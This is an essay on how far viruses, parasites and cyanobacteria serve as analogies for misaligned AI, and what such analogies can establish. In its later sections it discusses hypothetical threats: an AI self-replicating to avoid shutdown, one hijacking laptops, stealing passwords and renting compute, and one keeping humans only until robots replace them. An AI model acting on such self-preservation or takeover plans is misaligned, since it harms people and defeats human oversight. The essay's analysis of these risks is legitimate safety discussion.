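# Viruses, cyanobacteria and other self-replicators as analogies for misaligned AI

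## What a self-replicator is, and what an analogy with one can prove

A self-replicator is anything that, in suitable surroundings, causes more copies of itself to be made. A bacterium copies itself by dividing, and a virus copies itself inside the cells of another organism. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. Viruses and worms both need a host, which is the organism, machine or society whose resources and machinery a self-replicator uses to copy itself.

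People often bring up self-replicators when arguing about whether artificial intelligence could get out of control. The video-maker CGP Grey has argued from the example of viruses, which do enormous harm without intending any, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned in the 1980s about microscopic machines that copy themselves. Others point to the cyanobacteria that filled the air with oxygen, or to bacteria that survive antibiotics. People who make these comparisons are usually worried about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

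The comparison between AI and self-replicators is partly literal. A trained AI model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers in a file that a computer can copy. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions on a computer over many steps, and such software can allow it to copy files. An agent with access to its own weights, and to a second machine able to run them, could therefore be a self-replicator, though in ordinary commercial use people do the copying. It is harder to say whether anything else about viruses or bacteria carries over to AI.

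### A description that serves twice

In a 1948 talk, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. A machine that builds things from blueprints needs a blueprint of itself to build a copy, and the copy needs one too if it is to copy itself in turn. So the blueprint apparently has to include a picture of the blueprint, which has to include a picture of that picture, and so on without end.

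Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description in two different ways. He imagined a container in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. Machine A reads a description and builds whatever it describes out of those parts. Machine B duplicates descriptions but cannot interpret them. A controller, C, has A build the new machine, then has B duplicate the description, puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. Suppose the description inserted into A is of A, B and C together. The assembly then builds another A, B and C containing a copy of the description, and the offspring can do the same. The description covers only the three machines and is copied into the offspring, so it never has to describe itself.

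The scheme also allows evolution. A random error in the description of A, B or C will usually produce a machine that cannot reproduce. But if the description also covers a device that plays no part in copying, an error in that device's description produces offspring that still copy themselves and pass on the altered device.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) points out that von Neumann had this idea before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Cells similarly read their genes to make proteins and copy the same genes when they divide. Von Neumann drew the parallel with genes but said it was limited, because a gene probably holds only "general pointers, general cues", not a complete description of the organism. Anyone who argues from biology to machines would do well to state the limits of the analogy too.

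Real self-replicators can be much simpler than von Neumann's. He wanted a machine that could build anything, and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote the verdict that this is "absurdly overkill" if copying is the only aim. Some things that spread hardly count as self-replicators. Cotler and colleagues give the example of red dye, which spreads throughout water but which nobody would call a self-replicating organism.

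Every self-replicator, like von Neumann's machine, depends on its surroundings. His machine finds its parts ready-made and floating nearby, and *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, notes that the design also left out fuel, energy and any means of self-repair. The surroundings can do nearly all the copying. Nils Aall Barricelli, who in 1953 became the first person to run artificial evolution on a computer, had begun on graph paper with a strip of squares in which a number n reappeared n squares along at the next step. The number supplied only its value, and the rule did the copying. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that copying a computer file likewise needs an operating system that the file does not contain.

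General computing power does not make up for the wrong surroundings either. Cotler and colleagues built a simple simulated world, a row of cells changing by fixed rules, which can run any computation that a computer can. They then proved that it cannot support self-replication beyond the trivial kind, because its rules halt any two computing elements that meet or cross each other's tracks. So it is worth asking what any self-replicator needs from its surroundings. A file of AI weights needs at least chips, electricity and the software that runs the model.

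### Growth and selection

If nothing holds them back, self-replicators multiply exponentially. Start with N0 copies, let d be the doubling time (the time in which the number of copies doubles), and after a time t there are

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

copies. Growth of this kind always ends, because every copy takes up material, energy or hosts, and no supply of these is infinite.

Small differences in d matter a great deal before then. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin describes a test-tube example in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. When they added a substance that interferes with the copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes, while a mutant that resisted the substance doubled every 2.0. At those rates, one molecule of each would become about 25,000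 ordinary molecules and about a billion mutants after an hour, if supplies held out. Without the interfering substance, both kinds doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

Lewontin's paper gives the best-known statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and parents' contributions to future generations must correlate with those of their offspring. He specifies no mechanism of inheritance and no particular material, so the conditions apply to molecules, organisms or whole populations. They do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster.

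Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observes that evolution by natural selection does not require reproductive success itself to be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, the population gets taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success in the next generation. He also argues that selection does not need faithful copying. If the other conditions hold, offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. This matters for AI because a new model trained partly on an old model's output might resemble the old model without being close to a copy of it.

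### Copying, selection and planning

The debate about AI tends to conflate copying, selection among copies, and planning towards a goal, which don't always occur together. A million identical copies of a file involve no selection, because even a lucky copy passes on nothing that the others lack.

Planning needs neither. A planner is a system that works out what its possible actions would lead to and chooses among them on that basis. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a planner the same reasons to survive and gather resources. A system that wants to prove a theorem and a system that wants to sell shoes will both, on this view, do better if they are still running tomorrow and have more computers to run on. Nothing in the reasoning mentions copies. If it is right, it holds for a single system on a single machine that has never reproduced. Such a system might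 decide to copy itself, as insurance against someone switching it off, but then the copying follows from the plan. (How strongly any actual AI system acts on such reasons is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

Natural selection, by contrast, needs copying, or at least reproduction in which offspring somewhat resemble their parents, but it doesn't need a planner. Nothing in Spiegelman's test tube foresaw the interfering substance or wanted to survive it.

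Selection and goal-directed planning are easy to confuse because both are forms of optimisation, which covers any process that pushes outcomes towards a high value of some measure, and both can produce something that persists, spreads and uses up resources. But different things prevent them. Selection can only act on variants that have already arisen, so making every copy identical stops it. That precaution does not stop a planner, which can anticipate an obstacle it has never met. Conversely, a proof that an AI system has no goals would rule out instrumental convergence in that system but not selection. An argument that starts with bacteria and ends with a scheming AI therefore needs to justify the move from selection to planning.

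Evolutionary theorists distinguish the thing that gets copied from the thing whose interactions with the world determine how often copying happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that David Hull called the second the "interactor". For an AI model on the market, the weights get copied, and the interactor is the running chatbot or agent that pleases or annoys customers.

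### Three uses of a biological case

In an argument from analogy, someone notes that two things are alike in certain known ways and infers that a further feature of the first also belongs to the second. According to Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has produced an acceptable general rule for telling good arguments of this kind from bad ones. Counting similarities is not a reliable test. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments, but that is no reason to infer that congruent line segments gather in flocks. An analogy therefore has to be judged largely by what someone wants it to establish, which in arguments about AI is roughly one of three things.

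The most modest argument from such an analogy is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to an instance of it. If someone says that a thing without intentions cannot cause a catastrophe, a single deadly virus is a counterexample. The counterexample has to be real and has to fall under the claim, but it does not have to resemble AI. It shows only that intentions are not necessary for catastrophe, and AI may still lack something else that the virus has. Bartha distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion probable to some degree from those that only show it to be worth investigating. An existence proof can at most show that a conclusion about AI is worth investigating.

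A stronger way to use an analogy is to claim that the same mechanism is at work in both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and inferred that the moon had mountains, because sunlight catches peaks on Earth in the same way. The moon did not have to resemble Earth in other respects. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy by shared relations, whether or not the things related are alike, so a physical difference between a bacterium and a file, such as wetness, is not in itself an objection to this kind of argument.

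Bartha reviews three requirements that the philosopher Mary Hesse set for scientific analogies. First, the two things must share observable properties. Second, in the familiar case, those properties must be causally connected to the feature under discussion. Third, no essential property or causal relation of the familiar case may be known to be missing from the other. Bartha thinks all three are rather strict. The first would rule out analogies in mathematics. The second would have ruled out Benjamin Franklin's in 1749, when he listed twelve properties common to lightning and laboratory electricity and guessed that metal points would attract both. He didn't know of any causal connection between the twelve properties and that attraction. What counts as essential under the third requirement depends on the argument.

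He replaces them with two looser tests. First, in the familiar case, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature we want to infer in the new one. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. With drug resistance in bacteria, the connection is well understood: Lewontin's conditions hold, the drug kills some variants more than others, and the survivors' descendants take over. For AI systems, we have to check whether copies vary, whether later copies inherit the variations, and whether shutdowns or filters remove some variants more than others. If all of that is true, selection will operate on AI systems too. The comparison with bacteria helped us choose which theory to apply, but the conclusion no longer depends on it, because it rests on facts about AI. This is close to the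 view of the philosopher John Norton, who holds that particular facts about the case in hand, not a universal schema, justify an analogical inference. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no such schema.

The most ambitious use of an analogy is to predict that AI will probably behave as viruses do because it is like a virus. This treats similarities as evidence for the prediction, and it is hard to choose the right ones. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes it slightly more credible that Mars has had life. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars is the closer match to Antarctica. But the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold is bad for life. Someone judging by resemblance alone would choose present-day Mars, and could only correct the mistake by knowing what causes life to thrive or fail.

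A forecast also needs a fair sample. Someone can mention smallpox to alarm an audience or baker's yeast to calm it, but neither example is evidence of what usually happens. Finding that out would require collecting all the relevant self-replicators, including the unremarkable ones, and counting how many got out of control. Even then, people could disagree about which cases to include.

Defenders of analogies seem right that every forecast about these AI systems relies on a comparison, because the systems do not exist yet. Even the forecast that current trends will continue relies on a comparison with the recent past. This is a reason to state the sample and the count openly, whichever comparison one prefers, and people who argue from smallpox rarely do.

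## Viruses: dependence on a host and harm without intent

Smallpox virus and myxoma virus, which kills rabbits, are both poxviruses, a family of large DNA viruses. Scientists in Australia released myxoma in 1950 to reduce the country's rabbit population, and biologists have followed its evolution ever since. Their observations are probably the best record of a deadly self-replicator that depends on the animals it kills.

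### What a virus carries and what it takes from the cell

Outside a cell, a virus is a packet of genes in a protein shell, sometimes surrounded by a fatty membrane. It does not feed, grow or produce energy, and it cannot copy itself. In this state, it is about as inert as a file of AI weights on a disk.

Copying starts when the particle bumps into a suitable cell and proteins on the particle's surface stick to molecules on the cell's. The particle gets inside when the cell engulfs it or the virus's membrane merges with the cell's, and the shell comes apart and releases the genes. The cell's ribosomes, which are molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions, then build viral proteins just as they build the cell's own. Some of these proteins help copy the viral genes. Others form new shells, which assemble around the copies. The new particles leave by bursting the cell or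 pushing out through its membrane, and one cell may release thousands.

The cell supplies nearly all of the materials. Viral proteins are made from the cell's amino acids and new viral genes from its nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA), and the cell's fuel provides the energy to assemble both. Poxviruses bring more equipment than most viruses, including enzymes that copy their DNA, but no known virus has the genes to make a whole ribosome. In von Neumann's terms, a virus brings the description and perhaps part of the copier, and uses the host's builder.

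*Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) describes what myxoma virus does to a rabbit. A mosquito or flea picks up virus on its mouthparts while probing the skin of an infected rabbit and leaves some in the next rabbit it bites. The virus multiplies in the skin, reaches the nearest lymph node within 48 hours and destroys immune cells there. Several of its genes encode proteins that suppress the immune response. Infected cells probably then carry the virus around the body. The head and eyelids swell, and with the strain released in 1950 the rabbit usually dies 10 to 15 days after infection, although the immediate cause of death is unclear.

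The rabbit's death limits the virus's spread, because mosquitoes and fleas pick the virus up from the swollen skin of living rabbits.

### Whether it matters that smallpox does not think

People who worry about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, but CGP Grey thinks biological weapons are a better comparison. Grey made the argument on the podcast *Cortex*, and a listener transcribed it in a forum post, *AI as a powerful meme, via CGP Grey*. Unlike a bomb, a germ can escape on its own and then develop in ways its makers never expected. Grey also likes the comparison because it avoids the argument over whether AI systems think, since "no one is debating the intent of a lab-created smallpox strain".

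As an existence proof, this works. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century without intending anything.

But Grey goes too far in also calling the whole conversation about thinking a distraction when we are deciding what to do. Asking whether something thinks mixes up consciousness with foresight. Grey is right that consciousness doesn't matter here, since a chess program will take your queen whether or not it experiences anything. But foresight matters a great deal because it affects which defences work.

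Smallpox is the only infectious human disease to have been eradicated, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry cites it in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* to show how hard such diseases are to wipe out. Health workers looked for cases, vaccinated the people around them and moved on to the next outbreak, and in 1980 the World Health Organization declared the disease gone. The campaign was public and took years, so an agent able to plan could have read the vaccination schedule and tried to hide until the vaccinators left, or prepared a second host in case it lost the first. The virus could do none of this. Only a chance mutation could have saved it, and none occurred in time.

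Anyone deciding how to contain an AI system needs to know whether it can anticipate their actions. If it can't, slow and predictable measures may be enough, as they were with smallpox.

Grey also argues that AI systems will compete for resources, and that selection will make the ones that are good at spreading and persisting common, whether or not anyone wants that. One commenter on the transcript replied that computers copy code much more accurately than cells copy genes, which leaves less variation to select from. Another pointed out that Grey meant the incentives by which society keeps some AI systems and drops others, not the process that trains an individual model. The first commenter accepted the distinction but still thought that such incentives were a weak guide to what will happen.

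The smallpox example can't settle that disagreement. Grey says that smallpox germs "in some sense" want to spread, which is fair shorthand for saying that, over a long history, the strains that spread best left the most descendants. Whether AI systems will have a similar history depends on whether they meet Lewontin's conditions. Even if they do, selection might favour quite harmless traits, depending on what makes people keep a system.

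### The trade-off between spreading and killing

Viruses need living cells, and early theorists thought that evolution would make all pathogens steadily less harmful, according to *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*. They reasoned that a pathogen that kills its hosts destroys its only resource. Critics attacked this idea from the 1940s onwards, and a different theory replaced it a few decades later.

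The newer theory says that killing the host has a cost for the virus but may come with a benefit. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, set out the standard model. A simplified version is

R = b(a) / (m + a)

Here a is the virulence, the added death rate that the infection causes. b(a) is the number of new infections an infected host causes per day, and m is the rate at which infections end for other reasons, such as recovery or an unrelated death. Infections therefore last 1/(m + a) days on average. Multiplying that by b(a) gives the reproduction number R, the average number of new infections that one infection causes.

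If b were the same at every level of virulence, R would be highest at a = 0, and the early theorists would have been right. The trade-off model instead assumes that a virus which multiplies faster inside its host is both more likely to spread and more likely to kill. Then b rises with a. One simple curve that does this is

b(a) = B × a / (a + h)

where B is a ceiling on daily transmission and h is the level of virulence at which transmission reaches half the ceiling. Each further increase in virulence adds less transmission than the one before.

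To find the best level of virulence for the virus, put the curve into the first formula and divide top and bottom by a:

R = B / (a + hm/a + h + m)

Only a + hm/a depends on a. These two terms always multiply to hm, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. So R peaks when a = hm/a, which means a = √(h × m).

For example, suppose that h = 0.4, m = 0.1 and B = 3, all per day. The best level of virulence is then √0.04 = 0.2. This is how a strain at that level compares with a milder and a harsher one:

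| Virulence a (per day) | New infections per day | Average length of infection | R | Share of infected hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 6.7 days | 2.2 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.3 days | 3.3 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 days | 2.2 | 89% |

The mild strain has plenty of time to spread but does so slowly. The harsh strain spreads six times as fast but loses its host in about a day. Both do worse than the strain in between, which still kills two thirds of the hosts it infects. A virus can therefore depend on its hosts and still do best when it kills most of them.

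The result also depends on how transmission changes as virulence rises. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* explains that selection should favour an intermediate level of virulence if transmission levels off, and the highest possible level if transmission rises faster and faster. Few studies have measured which pattern real diseases follow. Cressler and colleagues say that demonstrations of the trade-off are "surprisingly uncommon", partly because the experiments are hard and partly because researchers often measure something other than what the theory describes. Relying on the exact numbers would be unwise for any actual virus, let alone for an AI system.

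Some predictions of the theory have held up better. A parasite that passes from parent to offspring needs its host to survive and breed, so it should be milder than one that spreads between unrelated hosts. Cressler and colleagues find strong support for this, including from experiments that changed how much a parasite relied on each route. The model above also leaves out competition inside the host. If two strains infect the same animal, the milder one may gain nothing from being mild, because the other can kill the animal anyway.

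### What happened to Australia's rabbits

A commenter on Grey's argument lists rabbits in Australia among the self-replicators that humans have handled badly. The rabbits quickly became a major pest after European settlers brought them in the mid-1800s. People later released a second self-replicator, the myxoma virus, to control them.

The virus worked better than expected, killing tens of millions of rabbits, and possibly hundreds of millions, within a few months. According to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, the virus reduced rabbit numbers by over 90%. The original strain killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected.

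To see whether the virus was changing, researchers collected it from wild rabbits over the years, injected small doses into groups of laboratory rabbits, and recorded how many died and how quickly. Laboratory rabbits are the same species as the wild ones, but their ancestors had not lived through the epidemic, so if a later strain killed fewer of them, the virus had changed rather than the rabbits.

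Within two years, slightly weaker strains had taken over, even though people kept releasing the original. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that these strains still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick them up. Between 1951 and 1980, most strains killed 60–95% of laboratory rabbits, with average survival times of 17 to 28 days, compared with 10 to 12 days for the original.

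This is the textbook case of a virus becoming milder, and the biologists Roy Anderson and Robert May used it to develop the trade-off theory. Their version differed slightly from the one above because they held daily transmission constant, as *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* explains. In their data, more virulent strains caused longer infections in surviving rabbits but killed more rabbits. In both versions, the virus spreads most at an intermediate level of virulence.

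Meanwhile the rabbits were evolving resistance. In early experiments on ordinary laboratory rabbits, the strains that spread best killed 50–70% of them, but harsher strains were more common in the wild. Kerr and colleagues point out that many wild rabbits were resistant by then. This may explain the difference, because a strain that is harsh in a laboratory rabbit may be moderate in a resistant one.

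The virus later became more lethal. Strains from the 1990s caused a sudden collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits, and some killed them faster than the original strain had. Kerr and colleagues then gave five strains from 2012 to 2015 to rabbits with no known resistance. Three strains killed every rabbit within 9 to 13 days, a fourth was nearly as lethal, and the fifth was much weaker.

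Kerr and colleagues warn that these results do not show a simple return to the lethality of 1950. The modern strains kill in a different way, often with bacteria overrunning the rabbit's organs. In an earlier experiment with a strain from 1993, antibiotics raised the average survival time from 11.7 to 16.1 days. Laboratory rabbits also lack the resistance of wild ones, so the modern strains are presumably less deadly in the wild than in these tests.

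Kerr and colleagues propose that selection favoured viruses that cause less inflammation in the skin. Such viruses can multiply there for longer, and mosquitoes and fleas pick up more of them. In some strains, suppressing the inflammation also leaves the rabbit defenceless against bacteria. If this is right, the extra deaths are a side effect of better transmission. The virus depended on rabbits throughout, both when it became milder and when it became harsher.

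### Whether parasites wipe out their hosts

None of this drove Australia's rabbits extinct, which fits a general pattern that Boudry applies to AI. In reply to three scientists who warned that AI might be close to a "Wuhan moment", he argues that even AI systems that escaped and evolved on their own would probably not destroy humanity. He says that in other kinds of evolution, parasites "rarely drive their hosts to extinction", and predators rarely wipe out their prey.

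Simple theory supports his view. *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (2005) says that in the simplest models, where a parasite has one host species and spreads less as that host becomes rarer, the parasite always dies out before the host does. In the example above, suppose daily transmission is proportional to the number of hosts still available to infect. R starts at 3.3, so it drops below 1 once fewer than about 30% of the original number are left. The virus then reaches too few new hosts to replace the infections that end, so the infection dwindles and the survivors can recover, even though the virus has no aim of sparing them.

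The available counts also seem to support Boudry. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a study that attributed only 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions, or about 4%, to infectious disease. They think the true share is higher, because disease is easy to miss and hard to prove once a species is gone. Even so, "rarely" seems a fair description of how often disease causes extinction.

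The biggest exception is a fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. It came from the Korean peninsula and spread around the world through the amphibian trade. Ben Scheele and others estimated in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019) that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species over half a century, including 90 presumed extinct. Only 12% of the species that declined showed signs of recovery.

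The decline can be very fast. *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction* reports that the mountain chicken, a large Caribbean frog, lost over 85% of its population on Dominica in less than 18 months.

Other biologists have disputed the totals. Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic..."*, said that the data and methods behind the figure of 501 were deficient and that nobody yet knew how many species the fungus had affected. Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020), in *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic..."*, defended the number and said their critics had assessed the evidence too narrowly. McCallum and colleagues later put the number of extinctions at more than 70. The dispute affects estimates of how often disease causes extinction, but Boudry's critics need only a few clear cases to show that a pathogen's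 dependence on a host does not always protect the host.

The fungus did not die out as the frogs became rarer because it had other hosts. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers had found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species they had sampled. Many of these species tolerate it, and tadpoles can carry it in their mouthparts. A vulnerable species can therefore keep catching the fungus from its neighbours until the species is extinct. The fungus also produces spores that swim, so a frog can catch it from a pond without meeting another frog.

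Myxoma had no alternative host in Australia. The American rabbit species that it infects with little harm were absent, so every strain had to survive by passing between the rabbits it was killing.

The native rats of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, had a problem similar to the frogs'. Both native species were abundant when collectors first arrived in 1887. A ship seems to have brought black rats in 1899, and within nine years both native species were gone. People saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths. A visiting parasitologist suspected a trypanosome, a single-celled parasite that fleas could have carried from the black rats. Most black rats survive the infection.

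A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, looked for the parasite's DNA in 21 museum specimens. They found it in six, and in none of the three that dated from before the black rats arrived. This evidence is limited. Only two of the six infected animals were native rats, and the researchers could not replicate the result for one of them. The three early specimens belonged to the other native species, so nobody has compared the same species before and after 1899.

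The black rats might instead have eaten the native rats or their food. Wyatt and colleagues consider this less likely, because a native shrew survived on the island until at least 1985, and black rats live alongside another rat species on several Pacific islands. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, a 2013 review, called the loss of the native rats the only mammal extinction with adequate evidence that disease was the main cause.

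If disease was the cause, the black rats acted as the reservoir, much as the tolerant frogs did. The island's small size would also have made extinction more likely. When a host population is small, an epidemic can leave so few animals that chance events kill the rest, even if the infection is fading.

Transmission also may not slow as hosts become rarer, for example when a disease spreads sexually or insects carry it between animals. McCallum and colleagues recount that at least 12 species of Hawaiian land bird disappeared around the time mosquito-borne malaria was first detected there, and that several surviving species now live only at altitudes too cold for the disease to spread.

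A replicator can wipe out a host species it depends on if it has other hosts, can survive outside a host, or keeps spreading when hosts are scarce, or if there were very few hosts to begin with. Boudry is right that such extinctions are rare, but we need to know whether these exceptions apply to AI before we can take comfort from that.

### Whether AI's dependence on people protects them

AI systems run on chips from specialised factories and electricity from power stations that people maintain. In *A Mutating AI Powered Virus* (2026), the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot, says that if all humans died today, the machines would stop working shortly afterwards. They could not repair the power plants, let alone run the chip factories and their supply chains.

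*The AI apocalypse myth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this dependence to argue for safety. It accepts instrumental convergence, so it assumes that an AI system with almost any goal will try to keep existing. It argues that a system that exterminated humanity would be committing suicide, because it would lose its electricity. The essay compares this to humans eradicating the mitochondria that supply their cells with energy. It adds that a suicidal AI system would have to fight humanity and all the AI systems that preferred to survive.

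This is a good objection to the idea that an AI system would deliberately kill everybody next week and then carry on with its plans, but it only works for a system that understands what it depends on and acts accordingly. Selection alone provides no such restraint. The weaker strains of myxoma spread because each rabbit they infected went on to infect more rabbits, not because they preserved rabbits as a species.

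An AI program that copied itself without foresight could therefore damage the society it relied on, and some of the exceptions that doomed the frogs would apply to it. It could have many hosts, so if it ruined one company's computers, it could keep running on another's. It could also last outside a host, since a file on a disk can sit unused for years and still work.

Myxoma harms rabbits because it multiplies in their bodies, but a program multiplies in computers, so its copying would not directly hurt anyone. To kill people on a large scale, it would also have to do something else, such as disable power or food supplies. The frog example shows that dependence can fail to protect a host, but it gives no reason to expect AI programs to do such things.

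A system that does plan could see that killing humans would be a mistake only while it still depended on them. Several commenters on the essay made this point. An AI system could persuade people to build robots, use the robots to maintain its power supply and build more robots, and get rid of humans only once it no longer needed them. One commenter compared this to Uber, which needed human drivers to make money but tried to develop driverless cars anyway.

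Viruses can escape dependence on a particular host by accident. *Enrichment and Reduction of Microsatellite Regions in the Myxoma Virus Genome* reports that in 2018 myxoma acquired four genes from an unknown source and became able to infect the Iberian hare, whose numbers then fell dramatically. An AI that can plan could instead work deliberately towards replacing the human labour it depends on, and people who want cheaper labour would be working towards the same thing.

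The essay concedes that AI systems will eventually stop needing humans, but predicts that robotics will take much longer than software. If automated industry is thirty years away, AI systems' dependence on people might protect people for thirty years, as long as the systems understand that they are dependent. The protection would be shorter if robots improved quickly or someone found a biological substitute for factories.

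For the period after that, the author hopes that very intelligent systems will be compassionate, as humans sometimes are when they protect other species. This may or may not be true, but it is a separate argument. Someone who finds it unconvincing can't rely instead on the claim that killing humans would be suicide.

Dependence is also much less of an obstacle to an AI system taking control than to it killing everyone. Hotz himself thinks a clever enough chatbot could take over the world precisely because humans have built so much infrastructure for it to hijack. On this view, human industry is to the AI system what the ribosome is to a virus, and a virus needs the cell to keep working only until it has made new copies. Hotz imagines a small AI model on a laptop in a coffee shop that copies itself to the other laptops, steals passwords and rents larger computers to run larger models. The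 story is speculative, although researchers have measured how well AI agents can copy themselves in tests.

A system that relied on people for decades would need them to keep running the power stations, but it would not need them to be free or even numerous. One of the essay's critics says that humans could survive as slaves or livestock. Cattle are in no danger of extinction, because people depend on them for food, but people still confine and slaughter them.

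Boudry allows an exception to his rule about predators. Humans drove several large mammals extinct in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. They could survive this because they had other things to eat, and they were unusually good at planning. Boudry answers that the mammals had no comparable intelligence on their side, whereas an escaped AI system would have to compete with well-behaved ones that people had bred to be helpful. That could protect people, but only if the helpful systems are strong enough and stay helpful, and the rarity of extinctions caused by parasites is not evidence for either condition.

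## Cyanobacteria: how microbes changed the atmosphere

Cyanobacteria are single-celled organisms that get their energy from sunlight. Unlike myxoma virus, which harms the animals it multiplies in, they changed the environment of organisms they neither infected nor ate. The air once contained almost no oxygen. More than two billion years ago, oxygen from cyanobacteria began to build up in it, a change geologists call the Great Oxidation Event.

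The rise in oxygen is beyond serious doubt, and it may well have helped to bring on an ice age. There is hardly any direct evidence for the other part of the popular story, that the oxygen poisoned nearly everything then alive.

### Why oxygen builds up only when carbon is buried

Photosynthesis uses light to turn carbon dioxide into organic matter, and it needs a supply of electrons to do so. Older photosynthetic bacteria took theirs from substances such as hydrogen and dissolved iron, which run short in most places. Cyanobacteria take theirs from water. In simplified form, the reaction is

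CO2 + H2O → CH2O + O2

where CH2O stands for organic matter. The oxygen is waste.

When a cell dies and decays, the reaction runs backwards and uses up as much oxygen as the cell made. A patch of sea in which everything decays therefore adds no oxygen to the air, however fast its cells divide. Oxygen accumulates when some organic matter escapes decay, usually because mud buries it. Burying pyrite, a mineral of iron and sulphur, also leaves surplus oxygen, because the bacteria that help form it use sulphate instead of oxygen to break down organic matter.

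Sediments bury roughly one part in 900 of the carbon that plants and plankton take up today. Kasting and Ji (2025), in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, put the uptake at about 105 billion tonnes a year and the burial of organic carbon at about 120 million tonnes a year.

On the early Earth, other substances used up even this small surplus. Dissolved iron in the sea reacted with oxygen to form rust, which sank. Volcanoes gave off hydrogen, carbon monoxide, hydrogen sulphide and methane, according to *On the Origin of Superoxide Dismutase*, and all of these react with oxygen too. Microbes called methanogens added much more methane. Kasting and Ji estimate that oxygen leaving the sea lasted only about four hours in air rich in methane. Cyanobacteria could therefore have lived in "oxygen oases", with plumes of oxygen that faded downwind, while most of the planet's surface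 had almost no oxygen.

Once oxygen began to build up, some of it formed ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that drives many of the reactions between oxygen and methane. This slowed the removal of oxygen, so more could build up. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* says the atmosphere "tipped irreversibly" into its new state. Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, say that the mechanisms controlling the length of the delay between the origin of oxygenic photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation are still unknown.

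### How geologists date the change

The best evidence comes from sulphur, which has four stable isotopes, or kinds of atom that differ in mass. Most chemical and biological processes separate isotopes by mass, so chemists can predict a rock's sulphur-33 content from its sulphur-34 content. In many rocks older than about 2.4 billion years, the sulphur-33 content differs from this prediction.

Ultraviolet light can produce such anomalies when it splits sulphur dioxide from volcanoes. Oxygen stops this because the ozone it forms blocks the light, and because it turns the different sulphur products into sulphate, which mixes them back together. The anomaly should disappear once oxygen exceeds between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth of today's level. Kasting and Ji point out that detailed models still fail to reproduce the size of the anomaly, and they favour a newer account of how it formed.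 Even so, geologists widely accept that it required air nearly free of oxygen.

Warke, Di Rocco and colleagues looked for the change in two drill cores from north-west Russia (*The Great Oxidation Event preceded a Paleoproterozoic “snowball Earth”*, 2020). The anomalies there were small, so they used the ratio of the sulphur-36 anomaly to the sulphur-33 anomaly. Ordinary mass-dependent processes give a ratio between −6 and −12. The older rocks gave −1.8, close to other rocks from before the rise of oxygen, and the younger rocks gave −8.8. Dated igneous rocks put the change between 2,501 and 2,434 million years ago.

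Red beds, sediments stained with rust, also appear around this time. They form when iron on land meets oxygen. Older river deposits contain loose grains of pyrite and of the uranium mineral uraninite, which oxygen usually destroys. These clues are less precise than sulphur and have exceptions. For example, the fast-flowing Indus carries uraninite today, even though the air is about a fifth oxygen.

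Oxygen probably rose more than once. *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* (Harada, Miura and colleagues, 2025) describes oxygen rising before the first of three or four great glaciations, falling back, and rising again after later ones. It stayed up for good from either about 2.32 or about 2.2 billion years ago, depending on how one interprets the sulphur evidence.

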